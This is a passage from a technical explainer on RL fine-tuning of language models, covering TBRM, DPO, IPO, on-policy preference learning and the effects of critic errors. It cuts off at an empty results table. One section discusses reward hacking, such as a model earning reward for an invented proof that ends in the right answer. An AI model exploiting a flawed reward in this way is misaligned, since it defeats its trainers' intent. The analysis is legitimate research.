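The residual method has trouble when next states are random, but appending a token always produces the same next state, so one sample is enough. TBRM also differentiates through $V(s_1)$ instead of freezing it as a target. On a fixed dataset, it is ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss, so with small enough steps it can't diverge the way TD learning can.

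Freezing the value can keep a model from learning the optimal policy, even in a tiny problem. Yuan and colleagues consider two actions with scaled rewards of 10 and 0, and a model that can represent only the uniform policy or the optimal one. If training starts from the uniform policy and freezes its value, the total squared error is 100 for the uniform policy and about 173 for the optimal one, so the model keeps the uniform policy. Without the freeze, the optimal policy has an error of zero, so the model learns it.

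### What the theorem requires

Yuan and colleagues prove that a model with a nearly minimal loss is nearly optimal, even if another policy wrote the data. The proof assumes the following:

- Some setting of the model's parameters represents the optimal action values exactly.
- The logits and the reference model's log-probabilities are bounded, and small changes in the parameters change the logits only slightly.
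- The parameters lie within a bounded region of finite dimension $d$.
- The $N$ stored responses are independent samples from one policy, and each token fully determines the next state.

With high probability, the shortfall in $J_\beta$ is then at most about

$$\sqrt{H\,C\Big(\beta^2\varepsilon+\frac{H^2d}{N}\Big)},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. $H$ is the response length, $\varepsilon$ is how far training ended from the minimum loss, and $C$ measures how badly the data cover the texts that the model's possible policies could write.

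Earlier theory suggested that a loss on whole responses would need the data to match the policy on whole responses. Yuan and colleagues show that matching state by state is enough, which is an improvement in tasks where many paths lead to the same state. This changes little for text, because the state contains all the earlier tokens, so matching the last state means matching the entire response. The mismatch also multiplies from token to token. If each token contributes a factor of 1.01 to $C$, a response of 1,000 tokens gives a $C$ of about 21,000.

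The bound is far too loose to estimate how much data a real model needs. Even if the data had perfect coverage and training reached the exact minimum, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and responses of 2,048 tokens would need about $10^{19}$ responses before the bound fell to 1, the full range of a right-or-wrong reward. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent finds the minimum. It is useful because it shows what the optimal solution looks like and why off-policy data don't change it.

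### Results against PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 mathematics models on about 17,400 competition problems. They ran PPO with the recommended settings of a standard training library, and every run had 760 steps. The table averages the published scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
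| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM scored about one point higher in each like-for-like comparison, though not on every benchmark. With one response per prompt, it took 22.5% less time than PPO and used 33% less memory on the larger model, since it has no critic to train. It was 3.1 times as fast per step as GRPO with four responses, but scored about one point lower. The gains in speed and memory are more convincing than the differences in accuracy, which are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

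The experiments don't test learning from stored data. At every step, the current model wrote new responses, and TBRM trained on those. In that setting it is much closer to a policy gradient method than its derivation suggests. Half the downhill gradient of the loss is

$$\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-V(s_1)\Big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)+\nabla V(s_1)\big).$$

The part with $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the policy gradient for the penalised reward, up to a constant factor, with $V(s_1)$ as a baseline. The baseline does not change this gradient's average over fresh responses. The other part moves $V(s_1)$ towards the average penalised reward for that prompt. So TBRM on fresh data works like GRPO without clipping and with a learned average for each prompt instead of a sampled one. Its scores are good evidence for that combination but weak evidence for Q-learning from old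 text.

The setting $\beta=0.002$ supports the same conclusion. It scales a reward of 1 up to 500. For a problem that the reference model solves half the time, zero loss would then require $V(s_1)$ to be about 499 and every wrong response to become $e^{499}$ times less likely. Training presumably stopped far short of that, so the guarantee for near-minimal loss didn't apply.

### Random replies from users and tools

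The assumption that each token determines the next state fails in conversations, where Hong and colleagues treat the other speaker's words as a random reply from the environment. The results of a web search or a program can be just as unpredictable. When the assumption fails, TBRM's loss can favour the wrong policy, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a model sends a message and the user's reply is good or bad with equal probability. The final reward is 1 after a good reply and 0 after a bad one, whatever the model writes next. The best policy therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities throughout. Dividing the rewards by $\beta=0.25$ gives 4 and 0, so the correct $V(s_1)$ is their average, 2.

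Suppose the model has two possible answers to a bad reply, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model, and the stored data contain both equally often. If the model keeps those probabilities, the squared residual is 4 for each answer. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the average squared residual falls to about 3.4. Minimising the loss therefore makes the model strongly prefer one of two equally good answers, because shifting the probabilities offsets some of the user's randomness in the residual.

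This bias arises only with stored data, where an off-policy method is most useful. With fresh data, the average update still contains the correct policy gradient even when transitions are random. A second independent reply to the same message would remove the bias, but only a simulated user or a repeatable tool can supply one. ILQL doesn't need a second reply because its regression for $Q$ averages over the possible next states, but it has the drawback of using bootstrapped targets.

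## Do offline preference methods such as DPO inherit these failures?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on stored pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred response in each pair labeled by a person or another model. It uses no critic or separate reward model, and the model generates no responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler and more stable alternative to PPO, whose value function they considered difficult to train.

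DPO never trains an estimate towards another estimate, so it can't diverge the way TD learning and Q-learning can. But as in offline Q-learning, nothing in the training corrects its errors about responses that aren't in the data.

### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same penalised objective as TBRM, written here with the KL divergence:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

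Here $y$ is a complete response to a given prompt. The KL divergence is zero if the two models are identical and large if the policy often generates responses that the reference model rarely would.

Now define a new policy that multiplies each reference probability by a factor depending on the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

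Substituting this into the objective gives $J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. But $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice.

DPO gets around this by solving for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

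It then assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

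Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ the implicit reward. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Each update increases the log-probability of the chosen response and decreases that of the rejected one, with less weight on pairs that already have a large margin.

DPO's labels and reference model stay fixed during training, so it does gradient descent on a loss function that doesn't change between steps. It has two elements of the deadly triad, function approximation and off-policy data, but it doesn't use bootstrapping.

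### Does the Q-function reading bring bootstrapping back?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss token by token. They read the language model's logits, multiplied by $\beta$, as action values, much as TBRM later did. Each token's action value then depends on the value of the next state, which looks like bootstrapping. But as in TBRM, the intermediate values cancel over a whole response, which leaves

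$$\sum_t r_t=V(s_1)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V(s_1)$ cancels as well when the loss compares them. This leaves the DPO loss, which depends only on the probabilities of the two complete responses. Training never uses one state's value as a target for another's, so it still involves no bootstrapping under this reading, which only changes how we interpret the trained model.

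As a consequence, each token has its own implicit reward, which acts as an advantage. To illustrate this, the researchers edited a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The trained model's token rewards changed clearly at both errors and barely elsewhere. This is a single qualitative example. The loss constrains only the total over each response, so how that total is divided among tokens depends on how the network generalises.

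The Q-function interpretation matters more when the model generates text. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. If the logits are action values, searching for probable text is the same as searching for text with a high penalised reward. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, keeping five partial responses raised the win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, meaning that the search finds responses whose value the model overestimates. Wide beam search can also harm ordinary language models, so over-optimisation isn't the only possible explanation. If it is the cause, maximising over the model's estimates leads to overestimation here too, but the errors don't feed back into training.

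### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain only comparisons between A and B, which A usually wins. The table shows the loss on a pair where A wins, with $\beta=1$.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
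| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.79 |

Both trained policies make A nine times as likely as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. Policy 2 gives C an implicit reward 3.8 higher than A's, although nobody compared the two. The objective behind DPO includes a KL penalty that would count against Policy 2, but the DPO loss enforces this penalty only through the responses in the data.

An explicit reward model could also overrate C, because it learns from the same comparisons, but bounding its scores limits the damage. If A scores $\log 9$ (about 2.2), B scores 0, and C's score must lie between them, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives C a probability of at most 17%.

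This is the preference-learning counterpart of extrapolation error in Q-learning. The error about C doesn't spread to other values through a maximum over actions, as it can in Q-learning, but it can change what the model writes.

The policy that training reaches depends on the network. If each response had its own logit, gradient descent would never change C's, and the policy would end up at about (0.84, 0.09, 0.06) when A is nine times as likely as B. A language model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update on A and B can also raise or lower C's logit.

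### How much coverage the data need

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove theorems relating this problem to coverage. Global coverage means that no policy the method could produce gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. With global coverage, the shortfall in $J_\beta$ is at most about $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference model.

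Without global coverage, a small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose the reference probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the best policy is (0.9, 0.1, 0). If the implicit rewards of the first two responses are each 0.01 too low at $\beta=1$, their probabilities fall to 0.891 and 0.099. The remaining 0.01 goes to the third response, which the reference model never generates. The KL divergence is then infinite and $J_\beta$ is minus infinity, even though the rewards are off by only 0.01 on the responses the reference model can generate.

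A real language model gives every text some probability, so its KL divergence is never infinite. But $C$ can be so large that the bound is useless. If each token in a 100-token response has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, $C$ could be as high as $10^{300}$.

Online reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage, meaning coverage of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The best policy for those scores does at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. The best policy's penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference, which is at most $2R$, so its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$.

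This guarantee has limits too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that online training could fail in the same way if the reward model's scores were unbounded, though developers commonly clip or normalise them. A moderate KL divergence also doesn't rule out large errors. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of about 5 could assign 10% probability to a response that is $e^{50}$ times less likely under the reference model.

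To test the idea, they added a KL penalty to DPO and measured it on responses that the model wrote during training. These responses need no labels. The method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), improved both measures on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
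| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had in earlier experiments with a similar setup, so controlling the KL divergence doesn't explain the whole advantage of online training.

### Why chosen responses can become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones. The loss allows this because the margin grows as long as the probability of the rejected responses falls faster.

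In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues explain it with an identity. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative as soon as the two models differ. Trainers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If it reproduces their distribution, their average implicit reward has to fall. In the experiments, the chosen responses did become less likely after such fine-tuning, while without it their implicit rewards stayed above zero.

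Song and colleagues object that the reference model usually doesn't match the chosen responses alone, since both responses in a pair often come from the same model. They attribute the fall in likelihood to generalisation. For example, suppose a model can give a short, medium or long answer, each with a reference probability of one third, and the data contain only comparisons in which the medium answer beats the short one. If the model represents length by a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and training gives that feature a weight of 2, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. Both answers in the data have become less likely, and the long answer, which nobody rated, now has most of the probability.

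If people like the long answer best, the model has generalised correctly to something better than its data, but if they find it tedious, the same update has made the model worse. Falling probabilities are harmful when the lost probability goes to worse responses. Neither the loss nor the margin shows whether this has happened, so somebody has to sample from the trained model and judge the results.

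Online reinforcement learning with a reward model can also make the preferred responses in the data less likely, as DPO can. Song and colleagues simulated 100 possible responses, each with 16 features, and used preferences among only the first 50. Both methods made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely.

They then tested DPO on 500 responses that shared no features, training on preferences among only half of them. The average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no information about their quality. Giving each response its own logit can't fully explain this rise, because plain gradient descent from equal probabilities would leave the unseen logits fixed and lower the total probability of the unseen responses. The rise must therefore depend on some other detail of the setup, such as the starting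 point or the optimiser.

### When every label points the same way

Although DPO has no bootstrapped targets, its implicit rewards can still grow without limit. Suppose ten people compare A with B and nine prefer A. The average loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If only one person compares them, as in many preference datasets, and prefers A, the loss keeps falling however large this margin becomes.

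Unlike in TD learning, this growth improves the fit all the way, because the best fit to the labels is infinitely far off.

A large $\beta$ doesn't remove the problem. To bring the loss for one pair down to 0.01, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of about 99 at $\beta=1$ and about $10^{20}$ at $\beta=0.1$. In both cases, increasing the ratio further lowers the loss further. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that when each pair has a single label, the policies that minimise the loss don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the earlier example, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.01, B zero and C 0.99 would be optimal.

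In practice, practitioners stop training long before that point. Hu and colleagues note that early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) keep the model closer to the reference than the loss alone would. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can also limit the margin, because the network can't fit all of them.

Training an explicit reward model on the same labels also pushes its scores toward extremes. But trainers can normalise or clip those scores before training the policy, and the KL penalty then applies to whatever the policy generates.

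Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the unlimited margin with a finite target. Its reward is the probability that a response beats a random one from the reference model, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Let $h$ be the log-ratio that DPO uses, without $\beta$:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

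With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ (here a different quantity from GAE's $\lambda$), the best policy makes $h$ equal to the difference between the two rewards divided by $\lambda$. The rewards are unknown, but Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that regression on the recorded labels has the same solution when the responses come from the reference model. A label counts as 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. Each pair appears in both orders, once with a target of $1/\lambda$ for $h$ and once with a target of 0 for $-h$. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

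$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)^2.$$

At $\lambda=0.1$ the target is 5, so the ratio of probabilities should change by a factor of about 148. Any further change raises the loss, even if A won every recorded comparison. The solution therefore still depends on the reference model.

However, IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem. At $\lambda\approx0.23$ the target is $\log 9$, and both policies in the table, (0.81, 0.09, 0.10) and (0.09, 0.01, 0.90), have an IPO loss of zero. Song and colleagues prove that IPO needs global coverage too.

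### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps improving a proxy for quality while real quality falls. With PPO, the proxy is the reward model's score. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO's win rate drop slightly late in training and asked whether this was over-optimisation. In a separate 2024 paper, Rafailov and others reported over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and related methods, where quality first improves and then declines as the policy moves further from the reference model. These methods have no separate reward model, but the problem remains because their implicit reward is also a proxy.

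The implicit reward seems less reliable than an explicit reward model on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preferences, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and tested how often each picked the preferred response. On data like those in training, the explicit reward model was more accurate in only 52% of comparisons between the two. On different data, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

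This gap also affected later training. Lin and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter model write new responses, then labeled them with one of the two reward models for further DPO. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Collecting new pairs from the current model

In each round of on-policy DPO, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the trainer updates the model with the ordinary DPO loss. The reference model stays the same throughout.

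Suppose the reference model writes C once in a million responses, and a faulty update raises C's probability to 0.9. Stored data from the reference model would almost never include C. In the next on-policy round, about 18% of the pairs would compare C with A or B, so the judge could correct the mistake.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how this changes the amount of data needed. If a batch is large enough to bring the model closer to the best policy, the new model's responses cover that policy better, which makes the next batch more informative. Let $C$ now measure how badly the initial model covers the best policy, let $R$ bound the size of the model's parameters, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error in those parameters. Up to constants and minor factors, the two approaches need

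$$n_{\text{offline}}\approx\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With $C=10{,}000$, $R=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, offline training needs about a million pairs and on-policy training needs about 34,000. Both need about $C$ pairs to learn anything, because on-policy training also starts with responses from the initial model.

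The offline figure is a worst case. The theorem assumes that the model is linear in fixed features and can represent the best policy, that the fit in each round is exact, and that the judge's choices follow the true preferences. If the judge is flawed, the model learns the judge's preferences instead.

The experiments agree with the theory's direction, though they can't test its rates. On Reddit summaries, Kim and colleagues compared five on-policy rounds with five passes over the pairs from the first round. Offline DPO stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass, while on-policy DPO ended with a much higher win rate. Both results are averages over five runs. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length:

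| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

Offline DPO achieved about 69% of the total on-policy gain. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, each method did better on three.

New data don't prevent every failure. REBEL, another on-policy method, measures each round's change against the previous round's model instead of the original reference. If every update is exact, $K$ rounds have the same effect as multiplying the reward by $K$, so the model eventually puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In the chat experiment, REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues corrected for the reward already learned in earlier rounds, and their version reached 44.1% in the fifth round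 and was still improving.

### The case for stored data

The coverage theorems are about what the data contain, so a well-chosen stored dataset can avoid much of the problem. Kim and colleagues prove this for their linear model by constructing a fixed set of responses that covers every direction in the feature space. If half of each batch comes from this set and half from the current model, two rounds are enough, and the amount of data needed no longer depends on $C$. They have not tested this on a language model, where finding such a set would be much harder.

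Training on stored pairs can also produce behaviour that carries over to new prompts. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which were in neither method's training data, the figures were 36% and 26%. These results don't establish which method is better, because PPO is sensitive to its settings and Song and colleagues cite several later studies in which online methods did better.

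Cost is a stronger argument for offline training when agents use outside services. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, measured about $350 in web search fees for 50 steps of GRPO, each taking 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent by imitation on 33,000 stored records of web research, then with DPO on 21,000 preference pairs, and paid no search fees during training. Creating the records required web access, but the team released the data for others to reuse.

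OffSeeker generated both the preferred and rejected records itself after the imitation stage, so the DPO data were close to on-policy at the start. DPO raised its score on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of finding obscure facts on the Chinese web, from 24.2 to 26.6. WebSailor-32B, a model four times as large that had trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of the same size, on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three, including BrowseComp-ZH, where WebExplorer scored 31.8.

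Those comparisons mix different data and starting models. The scores that Zhou and colleagues list for the same agents before and after online training are more informative, and the effect of that training varied widely. On BrowseComp-ZH, it raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-V2 from 28.3 to 44.1, a far larger gain than OffSeeker got from DPO, but DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

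## Can errors in the value estimate make the model pursue the wrong goal?

A model can learn something its trainers didn't want because the reward doesn't match their intention or because the critic mispredicts the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines the mismatch between intention and reward as the true objective minus the reward used in training. For example, a mathematics checker that reads only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound proof and an invented argument if both end in the right number.

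The critic's error is a separate quantity,

$$e(s)=\hat V(s)-V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the true value under the reward actually used, whether or not that reward is a good one. A perfect critic, with $e(s)=0$ everywhere, still predicts the reward's mistakes, so improving the critic can't bring the reward closer to the intention. It may even help the model learn to exploit a faulty reward sooner.

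So the question about critics is narrower: can a nonzero $e$ push the model towards behaviour that the reward itself doesn't favour?

### When the critic is only a baseline

At $\lambda=1$, errors in the value estimate mostly can't make the model pursue the wrong goal, because the estimate is only a baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient. A critic that overvalues every draft containing a table adds noise to the gradient but doesn't, on average, train the model to write more tables.

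Several common practices break the conditions of this result. Clipping is one, but only if the trainer takes more than one gradient step per batch. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clipped fraction was exactly zero in every run with one step per batch. Policy entropy collapsed or blew up in 8 of these 45 runs, compared with 23 of 29 runs with several steps. But the runs also differed in their rewards, starting models and length limits, and taking several steps causes problems besides clipping, so this comparison is weak evidence about the critic.

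Normalisation is another exception. PPO code often divides the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. This scales them all by the same factor, so their relative sizes within the batch do not change. However, the factor depends on the critic's errors and the sampled outcomes, so some batches count for more than others and the expected gradient is no longer exact. Dividing separately for each prompt has a larger effect because it changes how much prompts count relative to each other.

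A baseline can also go wrong by depending on what the model wrote. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on rewards for individual reasoning steps. One baseline subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step, so responses with more steps lost more. If two responses each earn a total of 1, and the baseline is 0.2 per step, a response with two steps starts with an advantage of 0.6 and one with ten steps starts with −1. The model eventually wrote each response as a single very long step. This baseline came from a formula rather than a critic, but it shows how violating the theorem can create a preference that isn't in the reward.

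### What bootstrapping adds to the advantage

At $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the advantage is the one-step TD error. Writing the critic's estimate as $V^\pi+e$ gives

$$\delta_t=A^\pi(s_t,a_t)+e(s_{t+1})-e(s_t).$$

The last term is the same for every possible token, so it cancels like any other baseline. The term $e(s_{t+1})$ depends on which token the model writes, so training raises the probability of tokens that lead to overvalued prefixes, as well as tokens that lead to reward.

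Suppose a model starts half its answers by checking its assumptions and the other half with a confident claim. The careful answers get a reward 60% of the time, and the confident ones 50% of the time. The critic correctly values the prompt at 0.55, but it values the careful opening at 0.55 and the confident one at 0.70.

| Opening | True value | Critic's estimate | Average advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
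|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Confident | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

With $\lambda=0$, training favours the confident opening, although the careful one earns more reward. The last TD error compares the critic's estimate with the real reward, which eventually corrects the critic's overestimate. The TD errors after the confident opening add up to −0.2 on average, but they only count against later tokens, not the opening itself.

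For other values of $\lambda$, the expected advantage is

$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\lambda^{k-1}e(s_{t+k})\Big]-e(s_t),$$

where the sum runs over the later states of the response. If the critic overvalues the next 100 states by the same amount and is right after that, the middle term is 99.4% of that amount at $\lambda=0.95$ and 1.0% at $\lambda=0.9999$. The usual setting of 0.95 thus gives almost no protection against errors that last for more than a few dozen tokens.

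Some errors, such as the value flattening that Li and colleagues found, erase information instead of creating a false preference. If the critic's prediction is completely flat, the change in its error exactly cancels the true advantage, so the TD error is zero. At $\lambda=0$, the model then learns nothing from that token, which is wasteful but doesn't push the model toward a wrong goal.

Errors that depend only on position also partly cancel, which complicates Yuan and colleagues' explanation for the collapse in response length under PPO. They attribute the collapse to a critic whose estimates rose as the response got longer. But if the estimate rises by the same amount per token whatever the model writes, the advantage of every token that continues the response rises equally, and the expected update doesn't change. The error can shorten responses only if it favours some tokens over others,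 such as those that bring the ending closer. The collapse is still the closest case in ordinary PPO of a critic's error producing behaviour that the reward didn't encourage, though exactly how the error leads to the collapse isn't settled.

### Does the error correct itself?

When a model moves towards an overvalued prefix, it produces more responses containing that prefix, and the critic then trains on their outcomes. If the critic's targets are observed returns, its estimate should fall. Suppose the estimate starts 0.2 too high and each iteration removes a tenth of the remaining error. Over a long training run, the errors pushing the model towards the prefix add up to about 0.2/0.1 = 2, the same as ten iterations at the original error. A frozen scorer with the same initial error adds 0.2 in every iteration.

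Ten iterations can still change a policy a lot. Once the critic is right, the updates favour the better opening again, but only if the model still sometimes writes it.

Undervalued prefixes are harder to fix because the model avoids them, which leaves fewer outcomes to learn from. This is why the agent in Young and Sutton's example never recovers. Correction also depends on whether the critic can distinguish the misjudged prefixes from similar ones, and whether it trains on real outcomes instead of its own later estimates. Even then, the critic learns to predict only the reward, so if the checker accepts lucky guesses, more data will reinforce its high value estimates for them.

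### Truncated responses

The critic also has to be trained on all the outcomes, including responses cut off at the length limit. The reward for a truncated response is a poor measure of the reasoning so far, so some developers leave these responses out of the policy update. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of leaving them out of the critic's data too.

Treat a whole response $y$ as one action. Let $C$ be the set of responses that finish within the limit and $P(C)$ the probability that the model finishes. A critic that sees only finished responses learns their average reward,

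$$J_C=\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]=\frac{\sum_{y\in C}\pi(y)R(y)}{P(C)}.$$

Differentiating this with the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla J_C=\frac{\sum_{y\in C}R(y)\nabla\pi(y)}{P(C)}-J_C\,\frac{\nabla P(C)}{P(C)}.$$

Since $\nabla P(C)$ is the sum of $\nabla\pi(y)$ over the finished responses, the two terms combine into

$$\nabla J_C=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-J_C)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big|\,C\big].$$

The right-hand side equals the policy update on the filtered data, with the filtered critic as its baseline. The update therefore trains the model to maximise its average reward among responses that finish, and gives it no direct incentive to finish. The baseline theorem fails because the probabilities of the finished responses sum to $P(C)$ instead of 1, and training can change $P(C)$.

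If truncated responses are left out of the average, a strategy that finishes 10% of the time with an average reward of 0.9 scores higher than one that always finishes and averages 0.5. Counting truncated responses as zero lowers the first strategy's average to 0.09.

The critic in this derivation is accurate on the data it receives, and the reward function hasn't changed, but the trainers have changed the goal by removing some of the data. The same algebra applies to critic-free methods if they compute the group average from finished responses only. In token-level PPO, the result is only approximate, because each token is compared with the finished continuations of its own prefix.

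Zhou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended programming problems with continuous scores. Responses could have up to 32,768 tokens, and PPO used $\lambda=1$, so there was no bootstrapping. With filtering for both networks, the reward among finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. In mathematics training with a limit of 8,192 tokens, filtering for both networks again led to more truncation and lower scores.

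### Keeping the critic's data complete

Their remedy is to filter only the policy's data and train the critic on everything. If $J$ is the average reward over all responses, the update becomes

$$\nabla J_C+(J_C-J)\,\nabla\log P(C).$$

The new term rewards finishing whenever finished responses earn more than the overall average. In the example above, the strategy that finishes 10% of the time has $J_C-J=0.81$, so the term strongly favors finishing.

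This doesn't fully restore the original goal. If truncated responses earn nothing, then $J=P(C)J_C$, and the push towards finishing has a weight of $(1-P(C))J_C$. The exact gradient, scaled to match, would give it a weight of $J_C$. The model therefore gets 90% of the correct incentive to finish when it finishes 10% of its responses, but only 10% when it finishes 90%. The remaining bias matters less as truncation becomes rare.

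On the programming problems, this version had the highest reward of the three and much less truncation, but truncation spiked and the reward dropped near step 160. In mathematics it collapsed later in training. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to noise in the critic's updates. For a linear output layer, the expected squared size of a critic gradient is proportional to

$$\big(\hat V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s).$$

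If the critic is wrong by 0.05 on two prompts, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 on one and 0.03 on the other, the squared gradient is about 27 times as large for the noisier prompt, even though the critic's error is the same on both. EasyPPO divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, so that noise contributes equally across prompts. It also splits the critic's batch into four parts and limits the gradient from each, which stops one extreme response from distorting the whole update.

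The table gives the best validation score that each method reached during training on three tasks.

| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|---|
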